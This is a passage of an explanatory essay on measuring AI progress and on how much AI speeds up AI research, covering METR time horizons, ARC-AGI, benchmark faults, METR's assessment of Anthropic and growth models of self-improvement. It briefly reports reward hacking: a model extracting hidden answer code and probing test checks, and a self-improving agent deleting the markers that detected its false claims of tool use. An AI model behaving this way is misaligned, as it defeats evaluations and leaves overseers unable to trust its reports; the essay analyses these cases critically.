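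The difference comes from the equation behind the ECI. ECI points work like Elo points, so a steady gain in points means exponential growth in a model's odds of solving a problem. Hours are not a natural unit of ability either. Todd mentions a common expectation that horizons will eventually rise sharply, because an AI that can plan and correct itself for several weeks should manage several months too. One of his readers replied that junior programmers who can handle a task of several weeks are often nowhere near able to run a project of several years. If the reader is right, going from weeks to years takes more new ability than going from minutes to hours, even if the horizon grows by the same factor.

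The doubling time of the time horizon has shortened. METR (2026) put it at 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but since 2024 it has been between three and four months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared how well several curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, in the logarithm of the time horizon and in an index of mathematics tests. It linked the change to reasoning models. Progress has therefore sped up on both scales, although the curve on one of them looks straight for most of its length.

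This growth is not yet super-exponential, because the doubling time has not kept shrinking. METR's estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days in January 2026, and the November figure of 3.6 months is slightly longer. The essay *METR Time Horizons* had predicted a return to doublings every seven months by the end of 2026, once companies could no longer increase their spending on the new training methods so quickly. That slowdown has not appeared. The evidence fits a faster exponential that began in about 2024, with no clear sign that the doubling time is now getting shorter or longer.

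### Chollet's definition and a puzzle

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill of the kind these tests measure is a poor sign of intelligence, since a developer can buy almost any amount of it with enough data or enough built-in rules. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Leaving out his weights for the importance of tasks, the formula is an average, over many tasks, of:

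generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the part of a task's solution that the learner could not have copied from its training. Suppose two programs become equally good at an unfamiliar card game. One started with 5 units of relevant knowledge and needed 15 units of practice, while the other needed 2,000 units of knowledge and practice combined. The first program is a hundred times as intelligent at this task, even though the two play equally well.

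Chollet designed his puzzles, first called ARC and later ARC-AGI, to keep the bottom of this fraction small and equal for everyone. Solving them requires only what a young child knows, such as that objects persist, how to count and what symmetry looks like. Each puzzle in the hidden test set has its own rule, so practice on other puzzles should help very little.

One of the original puzzles shows five pairs of grids. In each pair, the first grid is three squares wide and the second is nine squares wide. A pair of this kind could look like this:

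```
■ · ■        ■ · ■ · · · ■ · ■
· ■ ·        · ■ · · · · · ■ ·
· · ·        · · · · · · · · ·
             · · · ■ · ■ · · ·
             · · · · ■ · · · ·
             · · · · · · · · ·
             · · · · · · · · ·
             · · · · · · · · ·
             · · · · · · · · ·
```

A solver can find the rule by dividing the large grid into nine blocks, each the size of the small grid. The blocks at the top left, the top right and the centre contain a copy of the small grid, and the rest are empty. Those are the positions of the filled squares in the small grid, so the rule is to put a copy of the picture wherever the picture has a filled square. A solver might first guess that the large grid is a magnified copy of the small one, but magnifying would turn each of the three filled squares into a solid block of nine, filling 27 squares, and the large grid has only nine filled. The solver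 checks the rule against the other pairs and applies it to a new small grid. Most people see the rule within a minute or so, without having met it before.

### The ARC-AGI scores

GPT-3 solved none of these puzzles in 2020. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 solved 87.5% of a hidden set, at a computing cost of thousands of dollars a puzzle. By early 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 98% at 52 cents a puzzle, according to results verified by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

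The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, after removing puzzles that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of simple rules. The new puzzles combine several rules, or use a rule that depends on the surroundings. The best models at first scored only a few percent. Eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. A player must find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, and is scored on how many moves it needs compared with people. Humans can solve all the games. The best model at launch scored 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper "ARC-AGI-3". The foundation reported a score of 30.16% in "Claude Opus 5" in July 2026, and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" in September.

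Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day, using a different harness (the software around the model). The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. The second harness had context-management features that OpenAI had designed. Such features control what a model retains from earlier moves, which matters in a long game because the context window is limited.

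The model had the same weights in both tests, so some of the ability belongs to the combination of model and software. This supports Marcus, who thinks that recent progress owes much to tools and harnesses and less to bigger models. It doesn't support the claim that there is no trend, because an AI company benefits from the whole combination, whichever part improved. Under Chollet's definition, a general method for keeping notes is like giving a person a pencil, but hints about the games would count as prior knowledge and make the bottom of the fraction larger. The foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparison with other models, and that score alone is more than a hundred times the best from six months earlier.

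The rise was so fast that it probably reflects developers training models on similar games, rather than a hundredfold increase in the ability to learn in half a year. ARC Prize found a hint of such training with the earlier puzzles. It presents the grids to models as digits and does not mention colours, but in its 2025 results a Gemini model used the correct ARC colours for the digits in its reasoning, so it must have met such puzzles in training. The model still had to work out the rules of the hidden puzzles, which were new to it, but it had far more practice with the format than Chollet intended.

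The weak point of every ARC-AGI result, as a measure of how efficiently a model learns, is the amount of experience behind it. The test limits what a solver needs to know, but it can't measure everything a model has already learned. A model trained on trillions of words may use more experience per solved puzzle than its predecessor, even if it solves twice as many.

### Leaked, faulty and gamed tests

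Benchmark problems often end up in models' training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that companies used for years to advertise their models. OpenAI audited it in February 2026, found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and recommended that the field stop using it. To measure how much such leaks inflate scores, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new problems in 2024 in the style of a well-known set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models lost very little. Leaks inflate some scores, but an effect of this size can't explain a rise from a few per cent to over 80%.

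OpenAI also examined 138 of the SWE-bench problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its own collection of difficult mathematics, according to its June 2026 page "FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)". Faults like those in SWE-bench make models look worse than they are, but other faults make them look better. In an experiment included in METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain the software reviewed AI solutions that had passed SWE-bench's checks, and would have rejected about half.

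A company can also train for a test without seeing its problems. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only about 14 of METR's tasks took between one and a half and three and a half hours, that many of these were cyber security contests, and that METR had published descriptions of them. A developer who trained a model on similar contests could lengthen the model's time horizon considerably without making it better at other work. METR's later collections of tasks are larger, which makes this harder.

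Some models find the shortcuts themselves. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in others it used its trial submissions to find out about the hidden checks. The estimated time horizon depended so heavily on how METR counted these attempts that it was not a sound measurement. Such cheating takes considerable skill, so it is hardly evidence that models are stupid, but it prevents the test from measuring the skill it was meant to measure.

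### Uneven ability

The gap between tests and ordinary work is a stronger objection than any of these faults. Naam compared METR's figures with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal research tasks. Models at Google succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. The equivalent figure at OpenAI was 16 minutes, after he adjusted for impossible or badly described tasks. The benchmark trend would have predicted tasks more than thirty times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by timing people who are new to the project, while a company's own expert may need only a tenth of the time.

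OpenAI's data nevertheless show a rise. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt.com, reports that OpenAI's models completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours by the autumn of 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that staff might have changed which tasks they gave the models. It also calculated that its models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the ECI, slightly more than Epoch's figure of 14. The models succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

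The widest gap is in work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks in METR's November collection. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi describes something similar in daily use, writing that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. METR's results show how far the models are behind people, but not whether they are catching up, since METR has no earlier results on the same tasks.

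### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, an attempt to show that reasoning models don't really reason. They tested the models on puzzles they could make harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 moves and ten need 1,023.

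Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct method hardly helped. They also did much worse on less familiar puzzles. One model made about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after a handful in a river-crossing puzzle with a far shorter solution, which suggests that it relied partly on examples it had seen.

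Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the AI model Claude as co-author. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but the Apple researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. For the largest towers, a full list of moves would have exceeded the permitted answer length. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models wrote correct ones for 15 disks.

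His first criticism was right, but the second explains only part of the result, because models began to fail at around eight disks, when they still had plenty of room. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments in July 2025 and also found that models struggled at about eight disks. When they used only river-crossing puzzles that had a solution, a model could solve ones with more than a hundred pairs of travellers.

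A small, constant error rate would produce much of this collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it has an 88% chance of completing seven disks without a mistake, a 36% chance with ten and a 0.03% chance with thirteen. Its accuracy on the whole puzzle falls almost to zero even though its accuracy on each move hasn't changed. A sudden collapse is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped reasoning, although a constant error rate doesn't explain the shorter reasoning.

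In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a model to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They split the work into single moves and had several copies of the model vote on each one. As with ARC-AGI-3, much of the improvement came from software around the model, but here people also supplied the strategy. The Apple paper remains good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable over long sequences of steps. It is now poor evidence of a fixed limit, because models have since completed software tasks that take people days.

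### Discoveries outside the benchmarks

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected public records of new results in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for a change in pace around the start of 2026. It used new results because a model cannot be trained on answers that no one has found yet.

The clearest change is in cyber security. Researchers reported 9 weaknesses in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, in 2025, and 36 in 2026 by 24 June, about eight times the 2025 rate. In OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August, and AI systems found at least 18 of them. Serious weaknesses increased less than minor ones, and the number that attackers exploited grew much more slowly. Companies also spent a great deal on the search, so some of the increase reflects effort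 rather than better models.

METR found a likely but smaller acceleration in mathematics. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server doubled between January and July, though more papers need not mean more knowledge. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found no more figures, tables and theorems per paper than before. METR gave more weight to old lists of open problems. Mathematicians working with AI had solved three of these problems in 2026, one of them by finding a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Larger claims followed in the autumn. After OpenAI's announcement about a Millennium problem in September, a mathematician at Anthropic said in November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that others have independently verified the proof.

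METR found no clear acceleration in the improvement of algorithms. The chess program Stockfish, running on fixed hardware, has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. AI systems had made five contributions to a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, but together these accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. METR found this somewhat puzzling, since several groups had reported that AI could improve algorithms cheaply. AI companies may be keeping their best results secret. But of the fields METR examined, this one is closest to AI research, so the lack of clear acceleration weakens any direct inference from AI's results on proofs and software bugs to an intelligence explosion.

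### Which sceptical claims survive

Machine performance has been rising, at least on tasks with checkable results. Leaks, faults and cheating distort individual scores, but they can't explain how machines have correctly proved theorems that nobody had proved before. People who bet against this trend have also done badly. Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

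The narrower claim that progress has been limited to tidy problems, and has not reached work that requires judgement, can still be defended. Floridi's account of adapted surroundings would lead us to expect this. OpenAI's figures count against a strict version of this claim, because research inside a company is less tidy than a benchmark and the models' success at it doubled in about half a year. No one has yet measured how well models choose research questions or judge arguments over a long enough period to show a trend in either direction.

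The sceptic's position is easier to defend for intelligence in Chollet's sense. Models now solve unfamiliar puzzles that no earlier model could solve, which is hard to explain unless they have become better at working out new rules. But showing that they also learn more efficiently would require counting all the training behind each score, and companies don't publish that information. A sceptic can therefore reasonably hold that much of the rise in ARC-AGI scores came from more practice.

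None of these tests measures understanding in Searle's sense, so even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a machine would not refute his claim. But his claim no longer gives us reason to expect a machine to fail at any particular task.

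## How much AI now contributes to building AI

Chess programs became much stronger without helping anyone design their successors, so rising scores alone don't show that AI is helping to build AI. AI can help at three levels. At the lowest, a person decides what a program should do and the AI writes it. At the middle level, a person poses a research question, and the AI designs the experiments, runs them and interprets the results. At the highest, the AI chooses which questions to study. A company whose AI has reached only the lowest level can work faster, but it still depends on its researchers for ideas.

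### Writing the code

By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Winsome Marketing's summary of a post Anthropic published in June. Anthropic reported in the post that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Engineers' daily output had stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting lines to paste in, and rose faster in 2026, when models started to work alone for longer.

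Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. The 80% figure is even harder to interpret, because a company whose AI writes 80% of its code might be producing five times as much as its staff could write alone, or the same amount with staff writing less of it.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used an eightfold increase in code to estimate uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's output. He assumed that lines of code are as good and as concise as they were before 2025, and applied several standard economic models of how people combine different kinds of work. All of them gave an uplift from coding agents above 2. For example, if coding makes up 40% of research and output grows with the 0.4th power of the amount of code, eight times the code gives 2.3 times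 the output. But if half the new lines are padding, the useful code has grown only fourfold, which gives 1.7 times the output. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Joel Becker and colleagues, describes a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers chose at random whether the developer could use AI tools. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed the saving had been 20%.

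METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR (2026) concluded that newer models probably speed developers up, but the trial could no longer measure by how much. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, the trial underestimated its benefit.

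The first trial is therefore weak evidence about the models of 2026, but it remains a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. Surveys rely on the same kind of impressions. A later survey by METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had helped them around March 2026, with separate questions about their speed and the value of what they produced. The two can differ, since someone might finish a chart in a tenth of the time but only make it because it had become so easy. METR warned that people have difficulty answering complex questions about quantities.

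Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the real gain in labour at about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. Its author had little confidence in these guesses, but thought that well-informed employees would also choose a figure nearer 1.5 than 4. A true fourfold gain would have been alarming, because the author estimated that it would nearly double the overall pace of progress.

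Progress speeds up by less than the gain in labour because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a project takes a week of coding, a week of waiting for a training run and a week of deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the project takes two and a quarter weeks instead of three, so it goes 1.33 times as fast.

### Loops with a fixed test

Once started, some systems improve the tools of AI research with hardly any human help. Google's AlphaEvolve, which keeps whichever of its programs score best in automatic tests, found a way to run a calculation used in training the company's Gemini models 23% faster. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this is a case of AI helping to build its successors.

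However, the whole training run became only 1% shorter. These two figures imply that the calculation had taken up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that much. AlphaEvolve improved the code around the model but did not change the model's design, the training procedure or its own method of searching. Google's engineers chose the calculation and wrote the test, which was easy to write because a computer can time a program and check that its answers are right.

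The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to the popular picture of a program that rewrites itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, had proposed a "Gödel machine" that would change its own code only after proving that the change was useful. Such proofs are almost impossible to find in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with a coding agent, made up of a language model and the software that lets it read files, edit them and run programs. The agent studies its failures and rewrites part of that software. The system then tests the new version and adds it to an archive, from which it picks agents for further rewriting. It keeps older versions because a change that looks unhelpful at first can lead to a better one later.

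After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of SWE-bench problems, up from 20%, and 30.7% of a set of exercises in several programming languages, up from 14.2%. It had better tools for editing files and now tried several solutions before choosing one. In a comparison run where only the original agent did the rewriting, the scores rose less. The improved agents were therefore also better at making improvements, which is the kind of feedback Good had in mind.

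The language model's weights and the rules for selecting agents did not change, though. Better tools can help a fixed model only up to a point. To go further, someone has to train a new model, which costs far more than rewriting a program. The researchers also supplied the tests. One test rewarded agents for no longer falsely claiming to have used tools, and an agent cheated by removing the markers that the researchers' software used to detect false claims.

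Anthropic reported a more dramatic result on a task of this kind. According to Winsome Marketing, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up on a research optimisation task in a controlled internal test, whereas a skilled researcher takes four to eight hours to achieve about a fourfold speed-up. This is strong evidence that a model can beat people at improving a score someone else has chosen, but much weaker evidence about research in which nobody knows yet what to measure.

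### Carrying out research

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities". By this definition, the intern is on the middle rung at most.

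The intern still often needs human help. In OpenAI's data on its internal research tasks, a person had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its models completed, according to Help Net Security's "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI". OpenAI's next goal is much more ambitious, to build by March 2028 an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", as quoted in The Indian Express' "How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?"

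OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on dangerous capabilities, also set levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The next level, "Critical", requires a model that can fully automate AI research, or that lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI reportedly rated a new model High in a system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) dated 17 November 2026. If OpenAI used the 2025 definition, the rating would mean that the model is an excellent assistant to researchers, but not that it can replace them.

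Two case studies from July 2026 suggest why human researchers are still necessary. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?", Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two papers that had not yet been published, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors, who knew the questions well, judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar.

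Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail. But they show that the agents could build everything the research needed and still fail to produce research that an expert would accept. The code figures don't distinguish between these two abilities. The cases also make an Anthropic claim harder to assess. Winsome Marketing reports that in April Claude completed an open-ended AI safety project by itself, proposing hypotheses and running experiments without step-by-step instructions. The project reached at least the middle rung, and if Claude chose which hypotheses were worth pursuing, it partly reached the top one. But we can infer little about how often such projects succeed from one that a company chose to describe.

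In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and the estimate relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

Even if Claude instantly finished the 26% of Anthropic's research that it leads, and everything else took as long as before, the research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also assists with work it does not lead, so the true gain could be larger. Benjamin Todd has extrapolated Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter was, but people usually delegate the easiest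 tasks first, so the last quarter could take much longer.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these figures measures how much faster a whole company is moving. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic over 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models, figures on computing power and headcount, internal surveys and records of code. They also interviewed about 15 employees, but not on particularly sensitive topics.

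The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd thinks this version includes more coding and more "agentic" tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its own. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

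The result depends heavily on the choices behind it, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, explains.

| How METR estimated the acceleration | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, with Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
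| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | about 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

A speedup of 1.1 times would mean hardly anything has changed, while 2.9 times would mean Anthropic makes almost three years of progress in one. The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty within one method, so it makes the result look more precise than it is.

The drop to 1.4 may mean that Anthropic has gained more from AI than its competitors have, or that its earlier progress was unusually slow. Suppose a company's scores rose by 10 points a year and then by 19, so that it sped up 1.9 times compared with its own past. If other companies were already gaining 14 points a year, it is moving only 1.4 times as fast as they are, and much of its speed-up was catching up. METR accepts that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. Epoch's public index also fits this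 explanation, since its top score has risen fairly steadily since September 2024.

Anthropic's index, like Epoch's, concentrates on tasks with checkable results, so it may exaggerate progress in general. METR also gives reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had increased again recently, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects outside the tests.

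### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR had to separate the effect of AI from other reasons a company might speed up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR would find a marked acceleration surprising, because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute mean that other inputs would probably have to grow a great deal to produce one. AI labour is an obvious candidate because its use had grown so much. METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

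Reasoning models could be one of those causes. Epoch AI found that their scores jumped at first and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Epoch could not separate the effects of several changes that arrived within a few months of one another, including much heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power for each answer. It also found no acceleration on a fourth measure, which it built from unusual machine-learning problems. A company might therefore speed up because researchers had found a better way to train models, whether or not AI helped them find it.

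The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of the research itself. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI has raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level. If the pace has risen to 1.3 times its earlier level, AI's part brings it to 1.24. Both figures compare October 2026 with a period in which Anthropic's researchers were already using AI, so they leave out whatever AI was already contributing then.

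Anthropic's employees gave a far higher estimate. In informal polls on the company's chat system, users of its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was twice the figure employees had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them. Even if employees exaggerated by a factor of 1.5, as developers did in the 2025 trial, their real gain would be eightfold. Most of the gap between 12 and 2 must therefore come from something else, such as much larger exaggeration or work that AI has not made faster.

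People still do the research, with AI as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (his full statement is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This fits Dean Ball's suspicion that people specify most of the tasks. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. It also found no bottleneck that looked likely to stop progress within a year, but it was not confident in that finding and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

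### Why Anthropic found less in September

As of September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. It estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and gave a figure of 1.7 in its card for Haiku 5.5. These figures are closer to METR's 1.9 than "no doubling" suggests, since 1.7 is well inside METR's interval and 1.9 is also slightly less than 2.

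Part of the difference comes from the models each estimate included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that it had added newer models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. The most recent cannot have had much influence on an analysis from September.

The unreleased models matter because the released models' scores could also reflect one large jump followed by a return to Anthropic's old pace. In spring 2026 Anthropic drew a straight line through the scores of eight of its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months' progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model, was only one point above the line. To show a sustained acceleration,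 several of Anthropic's best models in a row would have to rise further above the line, and Zvi says the newest unreleased ones do.

The two findings can also differ because METR's 1.9 includes every cause of faster progress, not only AI. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, so Anthropic could accept METR's figure and still deny that AI had doubled its progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR, however, believes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

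In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its case that the risk was low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that could influence the answers. METR also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's criticism that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration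 that was occurring".

### What outsiders can check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and that its conclusions depended on that evidence. It acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

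McCandlish defended the removals, writing that a full account of what was speeding up the research would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they also mean that outsiders are least likely to see the most important evidence. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, in what KSL's article says could be the largest such sale ever. A finding that its AI speeds up its own development could attract investors but also alarm regulators, so the company has mixed incentives. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Its dependence on them for access is a more serious problem. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator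 METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and says that both had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish.

According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. This counts against the idea that METR found what it was looking for. METR also published the criticism that an omission in Anthropic's August report had made the acceleration look smaller, which would be strange for a company that only wanted to impress investors. So there is good reason to believe that Anthropic's models are improving faster on well-specified tasks, but less reason to trust the exact factor. There is least reason to trust the 80%, because nobody outside the company can repeat that calculation.

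McCandlish wrote that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy. A breakdown of progress by cause would be the most useful addition, because METR's public figures can show that Anthropic sped up but not how much of the extra progress came from its models.

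## Whether the feedback grows or fades

The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic could be the start of an explosion or a one-time gain. The outcome depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, but each discovery leaves harder problems for the next round. Several recent attempts to compare these effects start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 equation for how technology advances.

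### The growth equation

When researchers apply Jones's equation to AI, A usually stands for software efficiency. It doubles when a company needs only half as much computing power to get the same ability from a model. L is the amount of research labour, and the percentage growth of A is:

growth rate of A = k × L^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work among researchers. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.4, the same researchers make progress 76% as fast after efficiency has doubled. The constant k sets the starting pace.

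While people do all the research, L rises only as fast as the company hires. Once AI does it, doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows in step with A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress speeds up by itself if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

This is usually expressed as the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. The threshold is r = 1.

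| | λ = 0.5, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Twice the labour multiplies the pace by | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Harder problems divide the pace by | 1.32 | 1.52 |
| Each doubling takes | 0.933 times as long as the last | 1.07 times as long as the last |
| The first ten doublings take | 7.5 times as long as the first | 13.9 times as long as the first |
| Infinitely many doublings take | about 15 times as long as the first | for ever |

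With β at 0.4, the extra AI researchers slightly outweigh the harder problems, so the waits shrink and growth is singular. With β at 0.6, the eleventh doubling takes twice as long as the first, and although efficiency still rises a thousandfold, it takes nearly twice as long as with β at 0.4. Solomonoff's equations amount to λ = 1 and β = 0, which is why his community of machines reached infinity so easily.

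The two cases look almost the same at first. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 11.2 months when β is 0.4 and 12.9 months when β is 0.6. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a "reproduction number", which plays the same part as k in Fermi's pile. This number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. A company could pass the threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration, or progress rapidly for other reasons while still below it.

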